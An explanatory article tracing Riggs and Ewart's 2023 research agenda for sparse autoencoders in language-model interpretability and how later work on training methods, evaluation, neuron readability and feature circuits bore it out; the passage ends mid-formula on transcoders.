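# Riggs and Ewart's 2023 research agenda for sparse autoencoders, and what became of it

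## What did Riggs and Ewart propose in September 2023?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry will stand for something a person can name. SAEs are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by analyzing their internals. In September 2023 Logan Riggs proposed next steps for SAE research in *Sparse Autoencoders: Future Work*, a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for AI safety research. Aidan Ewart wrote one section. Both belonged to a small group that had spent four months applying SAEs to language models. The post combines loose research ideas with a few fairly definite expectations about how well the method would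 work.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Some of these numbers, or neurons, stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

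Larger parts of the model are no easier to interpret. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that attention heads, which move information between tokens, are polysemantic too. The residual stream is the running vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues argue that there is little reason to expect its individual axes to mean anything, because one could transform the whole space, adjust the weights that follow to undo the change, and have the same model with different axes. They also worked out a leading explanation of polysemantic neurons.

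Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, when one concept is active, others look slightly active too. This interference is low if most concepts are absent most of the time, since few are then active together. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks with five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

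They thought it "very unclear" how far this would carry over to real networks. More recently, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) added evidence, reporting that large language models show strong superposition and agree quantitatively with a toy model. Barez, Wu and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Superposition is also not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues worked through a case with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

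### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that superposition is right. Then each activation is a weighted sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, and the task is to recover the set from many examples of the sums. This is sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists were already using in the 1990s to model the visual cortex. The group's version, in the notation of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, has one hidden layer and two steps:

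c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is the activation, and each row of M is one feature, a direction of length one. The first step takes the dot product of x with every feature, adds a bias b and turns negative results into zeros (the ReLU function). The result, c, is a code: a list of how strongly each feature is active. The second step adds the features up in those amounts to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

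‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a number α, chosen by the researcher, times the sum of the entries of c. A larger α gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The length-one rule prevents training from shrinking the penalty by making the features longer and the code smaller.

A sparse autoencoder with the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can encode the activation (1.2, 1.6) as 2 × the third feature, or as 1.2 × the first plus 1.6 × the second. Both codes have zero reconstruction error, but their L1 norms are 2 and 2.8, so the L1 penalty pushes training towards the code with a single active feature.

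The same example shows why the encoder needs its bias. The dot products of (1.2, 1.6) with the three features are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Without a bias, all three features would switch on and the reconstruction would be (2.4, 3.2), twice too large. Biases of −1.6, −1.6 and 0 switch off the first two features and make the reconstruction exact. But they also switch off the first feature when the activation is (1, 0), so the reconstruction is (0.36, 0.48). One pass through an encoder can therefore miss the best code even when the dictionary contains the features it needs.

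Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger algorithms than SAEs because a very strong one might find features that the language model itself cannot use. Finding the sparsest code exactly has no known efficient solution, so the model is certainly not doing it internally. An SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers, and it can also handle very large datasets.

It was not obvious in advance that such a simple network would find the right directions. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested this at the AI safety company Conjecture, for the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions. The SAE recovered those directions over almost a tenfold range of penalties, which slightly surprised them. Activations from a small language model behaved differently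 enough that they wanted more experiments before drawing conclusions. By July 2023 Riggs had examples from a real model, in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. For the text "Let u be f(8). Let w", the SAE broke down the activation at the last token into 4 × a feature for the letter "w" plus 7 × a feature for "Let" followed by a variable name.

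### What the group had found by then

In their September paper, Hoagy Cunningham, Ewart, Riggs, Robert Huben and Sharkey applied SAEs mainly to the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Training an SAE took under an hour on one graphics processor. Later work often cites the paper's 2024 conference version, which lists Huben first and Cunningham second.

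To check whether the features were meaningful, the group used an automatic test from OpenAI. GPT-4 looks at passages where a feature is highly active and writes a description of it. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the correlation between predicted and real activity is the interpretability score. On Pythia-70M, the SAE features scored well above the model's own axes, random directions, and two standard decompositions: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds statistically independent directions. Cunningham and colleagues called the SAE features "far more interpretable", a judgement relative to these alternatives. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

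The advantage also shrank with depth. By layer 4 the features did about as well as ICA, and in the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives. The group could not tell whether the SAEs or the test worked less well there, because late features are often best explained by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown. Results outside the residual stream were mixed. In the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons between attention steps, many features were dead, meaning they never activated.

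The SAEs also lost information. When the group replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and this rise is roughly like going from choosing among 25 equally likely next tokens to choosing among 40. Varying α traded sparsity against accuracy along a smooth curve, which the group took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up an activation. The group also edited the model's behaviour on a name-completion task and traced one small circuit. The post builds on these results.

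### The list

The proposals fall into work on the SAEs themselves, work on circuits, and applications. Some are only one line long. Riggs wrote all of the agenda except Ewart's section, "Better Training Methods", and called the thoughts on how to pursue the ideas "half-baked".

For the SAEs, Riggs wanted to reduce three numbers together: reconstruction error, L0 (the average number of features active per token) and the perplexity gap (the rise in perplexity when the reconstruction replaces the real activations). L0 has to fall along with the other two because a plain copy of the activation has no error and no gap. On Pythia-410M, an SAE could explain nearly all the variance with 600 to 800 active features, but those features were polysemantic. The group had already added a term to the loss for the KL divergence between the model's output with and without the reconstruction, which measures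 how far its predictions shift. This narrowed the perplexity gap at similar sparsity but somewhat increased reconstruction error.

Ewart discussed which algorithm to use. Zeyu Yun and colleagues had used FISTA, an iterative procedure, to find a code for each activation, and then adjusted the dictionary to suit the codes. The group preferred autoencoders as closer to what the model might be computing, but Ewart thought FISTA might give a better dictionary. The group could adopt Yun's method outright, train an SAE first and refine its dictionary with FISTA, or keep the SAE's dictionary and use FISTA only to find the codes. Ewart also suggested nonlinear autoencoders, and variational autoencoders that learn a probability distribution over codes and have a built-in preference for sparse ones. The group had struggled to get more powerful methods to converge, and Ewart suggested softplus, a smoother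 activation function, as a partial remedy.

The remaining item was better measurement. Riggs had no way to tell whether an SAE with 20 active features per token was better than one with 60, wanted a "clean, objective measure of interpretability", and reported no good results from a first attempt at one. Until then the group had relied on counting dead features and on comparing dictionaries by matching each feature in one with its nearest neighbour in another and averaging the similarity. Features that are similar across two dictionaries are perhaps more real.

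A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. To find the features in one, Riggs proposed looking at which tokens activate a feature, how the output changes after ablation (setting the feature to zero), and which features in other layers drive it or depend on it. The first search needs care because a few odd dimensions activate on almost every token. The post's example for the second is a pair of prompts, "I'm Jane, and I'm a" and "I'm Dave, and I'm a". Suppose features A and B are active at "Jane", and B and C at "Dave". If A is the "female" feature, ablating it should leave "male" and "female" equally likely. The aim is to find the smallest swap of features that turns one completion into the other. The third search had already given sensible results. It showed that a feature for acronyms after an opening bracket depended on an acronym feature and a bracket feature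 one layer earlier. But it often found the same feature again, because the residual stream carries features forward.

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), an algorithm that Arthur Conmy and colleagues had published earlier in 2023, repeats this kind of search. It removes upstream pieces one at a time to find which ones matter, then does the same for each of those. Riggs wanted to extend it from the residual stream to dictionaries for the MLP and attention layers. It would be better still to read the connections directly from the model's weights. One could then write a feature as, say, 0.5 × acronyms plus 2.3 × open brackets without running any text through the model. The paper's appendix records one failed attempt at this between layers 4 and 5.

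Riggs and Ewart described their other circuit ideas more briefly. One was to compare the features active on a prompt alone with those active when worked examples or an adversarial prefix came before it. Another was to follow circuits across training and model size using Pythia, whose developers had saved many checkpoints and trained models of several sizes on the same data in the same order. The item "Turn LLMs into code" is a link to a rough draft that Riggs had written in two days.

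The applications lean towards safety:

- **Safety-relevant concepts.** Find features for truth, deception, sycophancy, in-context learning and the difference between training and testing. If a model runs some internal optimisation, narrow it down to a circuit and redirect it towards a chosen goal.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** Find the features that push a preference model's score very high or very low. This is the model that scores responses as human raters would. Also compare a language model's features before and after RLHF.
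- **Adversarial attacks.** See which features an attack activates and what feeds them, and build new attacks by searching only over features.
- **Mechanistic anomaly detection.** Flag inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. If normal text activates features A, B and C and a new input activates B, C and D, the difference is a discrete one that might be easier to catch than a shift in continuous numbers.
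- **Activation engineering.** Steer the model, that is, change its behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations. Features might also help to choose the tokens at which to add it, such as names for a "female" direction.
- **"Fun stuff".** Look for features behind moves in Othello and chess, or behind motor commands.

A reader commented on the post to ask for trained SAEs that others could use. The group planned to release them for both Pythia models and probably for GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model with 12 layers.

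### Predictions and warnings

Most of these items are tasks, such as "Compare features before and after RLHF", so they can't turn out false. A handful are claims, or at least questions with a definite answer.

The boldest claim is Riggs's belief that the group was "quite close to finding all the features for one layer in GPT2 small". He based this on a preliminary result in the group's announcement of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*. With KL divergence in the loss and about 60 active features per token, replacing layer 4 of GPT-2 small raised perplexity by only 2.6. The group was more cautious in the announcement, answering "No" under the heading "Did We Find All the Features?" It suggested that either someone better at the mathematics could close the gap, or some features are not directions, in which case no SAE of this kind would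 find them. The group also worried that if every further 1,000 features only halves the remaining error, perfect reconstruction would take infinitely many features. Neither the agenda nor the announcement defines "all the features", so a test of the claim has to rely on the perplexity gap, sparsity, and some judgement of whether each feature means one thing.

Researchers usually obtain a steering direction from examples, for instance by subtracting the model's activations on one set of texts from those on a contrasting set. Riggs predicted that directions from an SAE's dictionary would generalise better, and recommended comparing them with current methods. For truth, deception and related concepts, Riggs only asked whether features "generalize better than baselines", without naming a baseline. An obvious candidate is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. Riggs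 was also tentative about anomaly detection, writing that discrete features "may" give a better trade-off between catching anomalies and raising false alarms than continuous methods.

Riggs reported that sparser SAEs had so far been more monosemantic, meaning each feature responded to only one concept, both on inspection by hand and on the automatic test. Everyone in the group was using sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability on that basis. Ewart warned that the link between sparsity and interpretability "might break down very quickly" with more complex methods, and suspected that stronger autoencoders might need some other constraint in place of sparsity.

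## Did better training bring researchers close to finding all the features?

Better training made SAEs sparser and more accurate after 2023, and some of the gains came from ideas on the list. It did not bring researchers close to a complete set of features. Later tests showed that an SAE can do well on reconstruction and sparsity while missing most of the directions it should find.

### Training on the model's output

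Riggs had reported that adding KL divergence to the loss narrowed the perplexity gap. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, went further and dropped reconstruction error from the loss. They argued that an SAE trained on reconstruction may waste capacity on parts of the activation that hardly affect the model's predictions. Their end-to-end SAE puts its output in place of the activation, runs the rest of the language model with its weights frozen, and minimises

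KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖c‖₁

Here y is the model's normal prediction of the next token, ŷ is its prediction with the SAE inserted, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

They tested this on GPT-2 small, the model Riggs's claim was about. At layer 6, an ordinary SAE with 69.4 active features per token raised the model's loss by 0.145, which takes perplexity from about 23 to about 27. An end-to-end SAE raised the loss by the same amount with only 27.5 active features per token, but took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

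The end-to-end SAE reconstructed activations much worse at every later layer, even though the final predictions were just as good. The model may therefore have been computing its answers differently, which is a problem for anyone studying how it normally works. The SAE's features also changed from one random seed to the next. Braun and colleagues then added a penalty for errors at later layers. This version needed 36.8 active features, raised the loss by 0.125, and kept later activations about as close to the originals as an ordinary SAE did. A later method uses less compute by training an SAE in the usual way and adding the KL term only during a short fine-tune at the end.

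### Better codes

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the L1 penalty favours smaller code entries even when the same features stay active. If an activation is exactly 2 × one feature, minimising (2 − c)² + αc over the code entry c gives c = 2 − α/2, so the SAE always understates the feature's strength.

Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries of the code and needs no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so that a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold and penalises the number of active features instead of their size. A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the activation at several dictionary sizes, one nested inside the next.

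In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared designs on artificial 768-dimensional activations, each a sum of about 60 known directions. They also tried Ewart's proposal to keep a trained dictionary and compute the codes with FISTA. The codes reported below have between 60 and 93 active features on average.

| Design | True directions | Variance explained, one encoder pass | Variance explained, FISTA codes | Similarity to true directions |
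|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 3,072 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ReLU with L1 | 6,144 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| ReLU with L1 | 9,216 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right directions. With 3,072 directions, TopK explains far more of the variance than the older design, but the two dictionaries are equally good. Most of the difference comes from the codes, and recomputing them with FISTA nearly removes it. With 9,216 directions, the two designs explain similar amounts of variance, but the TopK dictionary is mostly wrong and FISTA helps little.

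Ewart's more ambitious option was to use FISTA throughout training, as Yun and colleagues had. Choi and colleagues also did this. On Pythia-160M, FISTA alone left 9,767 of 12,288 features dead. Ewart's group had also had trouble getting stronger methods to converge. Choi and colleagues fixed the problem with two additions. One re-estimates the size of each active entry without the L1 penalty, and the other penalises features that are active together and point in similar directions. The full method recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On two language models and two vision models, its dictionaries agreed across random seeds 17.6% better than the average of six other designs, though only 1.9% better than the best of them.

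That best rival was close to a matching-pursuit SAE, which also builds its codes step by step. It picks the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts it, and repeats on what remains. In the earlier example with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), this gets both (1.2, 1.6) and (1, 0) exactly right, which a single encoder pass could not do. But on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, single features from the matching-pursuit SAE were worse at picking out labelled concepts than those from the other designs. Choi and colleagues' features did about as well as ordinary ones. So Ewart was right that FISTA might give a better dictionary, at least if better means more reproducible. But FISTA takes more compute to run, and nobody has shown the same gain on models with billions of parameters.

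### Concepts that are not directions

The group had worried in 2023 that some features might not be directions. The MIT thesis *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* partly confirmed this, finding that language models represent the days of the week and the months as circles, and use those circles. An SAE can still give each day its own feature, but the circle then shows up only in the angles between the seven features. Bilinear autoencoders, one attempt at the nonlinear alternative Ewart had in mind, describe activations with quadratic functions, which can capture curved shapes.

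Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours at four different strengths. If a direction stands for a concept, adding more of it should give more of that concept. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for one task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated one. Because the vectors were trained to have these effects, they show that a model can respond to directions this way, but not that it usually does. Still, they are a reason to test what a feature does at several strengths before trusting its label.

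### Are 20 active features better than 60?

Riggs had left this question open. There is now good evidence that sparser can be worse.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of nine sizes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature fired on at least 88% of the inputs for each of four starting letter pairs, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, "ab", "ap" and "as" had features of their own. This is feature splitting, where a broad feature in a small SAE gives way to narrower ones in a larger SAE. A broad "a" feature remained. It still fired on every "ah" input but on only 24% of the "ab" inputs. This is feature absorption. The "ab" feature had replaced the broad feature on many "ab" inputs, and the broad feature's label would not reveal that gap.

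Sparsity explains the gap, because an SAE can represent an "ab" input with one active feature that blends "a" and "ab", instead of the two separate features a faithful code would use. The learned "ab" direction was about 0.85 × "ab" plus 0.36 × "a". The broad feature came back in the largest SAEs, which could use 128 active features per text, compared with 32 for the small ones. When Peng and colleagues allowed the small SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. Ewart had expected the link between sparsity and interpretability to fail for more complex methods, but here it failed for a fairly ordinary one.

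Two projects tried to supply the objective measure that Riggs wanted. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues, including Riggs, trained SAEs on models of chess and Othello. The state of the board gives a list of true concepts, such as a knight on a certain square, so researchers can measure what proportion of them an SAE learns (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*). Ordinary text has no such list, so SAEBench, a 2025 test suite also led by Karvonen, combines many indirect measures, including how well single features track labelled concepts and whether editing features changes one fact without disturbing others.

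In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) then tested how well an SAE does on such tests if it has learned very little. In one baseline they fixed the dictionary at random directions and trained the rest. In another they fixed the encoder's weights, and in a third they let each dictionary direction move only slightly from its random start. On Gemma-2-2B the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot of room in 2,304 dimensions. Even so, the differences are too small for these scores to show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

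Thomas Heap and colleagues had raised a similar doubt in 2025 by training SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists their work among several cases in which interpretability methods give plausible explanations of untrained networks. A description can fit a feature well because the input text has structure, regardless of what the model does with that text.

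### How close was "quite close"?

Riggs had based that claim on a small perplexity gap. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that such gaps are less impressive than they look. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An SAE might capture only half of the features, or a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that converting loss into computing power is hard to do well, but agreed with the general point.

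A year after the post, Riggs co-wrote a paper that gave some of the best evidence against his own claim. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (Riggs published as Smith) studied what SAEs fail to rebuild in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear function of the activation predicted about half of the error. It should not have predicted the error that well if the error were only rare features that the SAE had not yet learned. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

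Engels and colleagues then split the error into the part that a linear function can predict and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. In the middle layers, with about 60 active features, larger dictionaries reduced the linear part but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. Finding better codes for each activation, which Google DeepMind researchers had also tried in 2024, reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly. If the trend continues, no dictionary of this kind will be large enough to explain everything. The group had expressed a similar worry in its 2023 announcement.

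The group's nearest-neighbour measure of agreement between dictionaries, mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), has some support. In the artificial tests by Choi and colleagues, methods whose dictionaries agreed more across seeds also came closer to the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. On the vision model CLIP, though, only about 4,000 of an ordinary SAE's 12,288 features recurred across three seeds. The FISTA-based method raised this to about 9,000. Near-copies can also inflate agreement scores. Without the penalty on similar features, the FISTA-based method's dictionaries agreed even more, but thousands of entries were duplicates. MMCS is especially prone to this inflation because many features can share one nearest neighbour, whereas Choi and colleagues matched features one to one.

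Korznikov and colleagues ran a more direct test on artificial data. They mixed 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were far more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs found 7–9% of the directions, and TopK found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and the other three found almost none.

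These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Choi and colleagues used more dimensions and less crowding, and found that ordinary SAEs could recover nearly everything and that TopK broke down sooner than the older L1 design. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Alexis D. (2026) ran thousands of fits on data with overlapping concepts and never recovered the full dictionary, even when reconstruction was nearly perfect. The learned codes were about ten times denser than the true ones. Nobody knows which of these artificial set-ups is most like a language model.

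Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume that a model's vectors are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and prove that an SAE too small to hold the whole set should still find the most common ones. The proof guarantees that an SAE of size m finds feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the feature is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the combined frequency of all features ranked below the m-th. If frequency falls with the square of rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary four times as large guarantees twice as many features. In simulations SAEs found many more than the guarantee.

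The theory predicts that features in a small SAE should survive in larger ones, and they mostly did. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% matched, compared with at most 15% for PCA. However, a cosine similarity of only 0.7 counted as a match, and the results come from embedding models rather than the language model layers that Riggs had in mind. They are still compatible with the failures on artificial data, because in both cases the features that SAEs find reliably are the common ones. The 2023 group may well have been finding real features, and been wrong mainly about how many were left to find.

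### Were the neurons readable all along?

Researchers developed SAEs because individual neurons seemed unreadable. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic study by Turner, Wu and Batson, still took polysemantic neurons as its starting point. Two months later, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that view with the working hypothesis that the field misread its classic examples of superposition and that researchers can study most neurons directly.

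From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent jumble to neurons expanding from their first meaning. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what one counts as "one thing" and how many weak activations one includes.

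The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. A judge model given a written description of a neuron could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

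That leaves 320 active neurons per layer, several times the 20 or 60 features that Riggs was considering. But the 2.9% increase in loss covers every layer at once, while the ordinary SAE that Braun and colleagues tested on GPT-2 small raised the loss by 4.6% at a single layer. The models are too different for a strict comparison, but neurons have the advantage that they don't need to be reconstructed.

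Shone and Dunlap quickly replied with *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, which supports the general idea. They looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on inputs that have little in common, such as references to the password cracker John the Ripper and to the writer of the fourth Gospel, but adds the token "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

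The sparsity result looks weaker across more models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 of them at the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 to about 286,000 in the largest. Goodfire had also left one always-active expert out of its count, and including it raises the share of active neurons its rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results rest on, and whether they hold for gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns introduced for the first time in the prompt, where safety researchers would most need an explanation.

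Goodfire's evidence is also about MLP neurons, while the 2023 group worked mainly on the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks models compress extra features into the residual stream but not into their MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, SAEs on MLP layers have lost much of their purpose, but researchers still need something like a dictionary for the residual stream.

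## Could features be connected into circuits?

A dictionary shows which features are active, but not how the model uses them. Since 2023, researchers have traced how features combine in many small cases, including some in a commercial model. The circuits are still partial, and the best-known method gives satisfying results on about a quarter of prompts. Riggs has since moved to a different approach.

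### Three ways to study a feature

Riggs wanted to study each feature through its inputs, its effects and its causes. An apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues found shows why inputs alone are not enough. It activates most strongly on apostrophes, but when the group ablated it, the prediction that fell most was "s", as in "let's". Two other features cover the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't", so the label "apostrophes" would have been too broad.

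Suppose that in the post's Jane and Dave example, feature A is active only for Jane and adds 2 to the model's raw score for "female". Feature C is active only for Dave and adds 2 to the score for "male", while feature B is active for both and affects both scores equally. If the model chooses only between these two words, the post's edits should have the following effects.

| Prompt and edit | A, B, C | Chance of "female" |
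|---|---|---|
| Jane, no edit | 1, 1, 0 | 88% |
| Jane, A ablated | 0, 1, 0 | 50% |
| Jane, A swapped for C | 0, 1, 1 | 12% |
| Dave, no edit | 0, 1, 1 | 12% |

The 50% figure is right only if the model has no default. If the model leans towards "male" whenever no gender feature is active, ablating A will give less than 50% even though A is the "female" feature. The swap avoids this problem because it should give the same answer as the Dave prompt whatever the default is. But it can still fail if the SAE didn't capture everything that distinguishes Jane from Dave, since the edit leaves the reconstruction error unchanged.

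### What the group showed in 2023

Cunningham and colleagues carried out this kind of swap on sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They also ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the features active there. Then they returned to the original sentence and changed the activation x at each token to

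x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

where cⱼ is the strength of feature j on the original sentence, c̄ⱼ is its strength on the Vanessa version, and fⱼ is its direction. The sum covers only the features they chose to patch. They used ACDC to rank the features by how much each one helped.

In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, SAE features needed fewer patches and smaller edits than PCA directions to move the model's predictions towards the Vanessa version. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. But the sparser dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target, because they had lost more information. PCA is also a fairly weak baseline. The experiment edits one layer at a time, so it shows where the model stores the name but not how it selects it.

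The group's other demonstration did trace a computation. They started from a feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M that fires inside brackets and predicts the closing one. They took 20 passages where its activation was at least half its maximum, ablated the previous layer's features one at a time, and ranked them by how much the original feature's activation fell. They then repeated this for the top-ranked features to build a tree reaching back through the layers. The tree included features for things that come before a closing bracket, such as dates and acronyms. The method needs a new run of the model for every feature it tests. The tree also covers only the residual stream, so it shows that one feature depends on another, but not what the attention and MLP layers between them do.

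### Adding the MLP and attention layers

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, took up the proposal to cover these layers. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, with some help from Riggs. To avoid ablating features one at a time, they estimated each feature's effect as

effect ≈ gradient × change in the feature

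The gradient is how fast the output changes as the feature grows. In the Jane and Dave example, let the output be the score for "female" minus the score for "male". Replacing Jane with Dave takes A from 1 to 0 with a gradient of 2, and C from 0 to 1 with a gradient of −2, so each has an effect of −2. B has no effect because it doesn't change. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every feature. Marks and colleagues mostly used a slower version that averages the gradient over ten points, because the faster one underestimated effects in the early layers.

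They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, for example whether "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "do" or "does". Circuits of fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. The comparison is biased toward features for two reasons. First, the feature circuits also include the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes, and each error is a whole vector that nobody can interpret. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model. Second, the "neurons" include axes of the residual stream, which there was little reason to expect to mean anything. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues instead that circuits of neurons can be small.

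The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand had 86 nodes and explained only 21% of the performance, but it still revealed two paths. One detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. The other carries that information to the end of the clause that separates subject and verb.

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so it mostly learned gender. They inspected the 67 features in its circuit and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0%. They abandoned the same procedure with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

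### Replacing the MLPs

A circuit of SAE features must still pass through the MLPs, where one feature may affect another through thousands of neurons. The strength of the connection then changes from one input to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one sentence. This example does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature.

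Their solution is the transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, z is the list of feature strengths, and λ sets the sparsity penalty. Each feature has an encoder direction e, which it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder direction d, which it writes back. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same token is then

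zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

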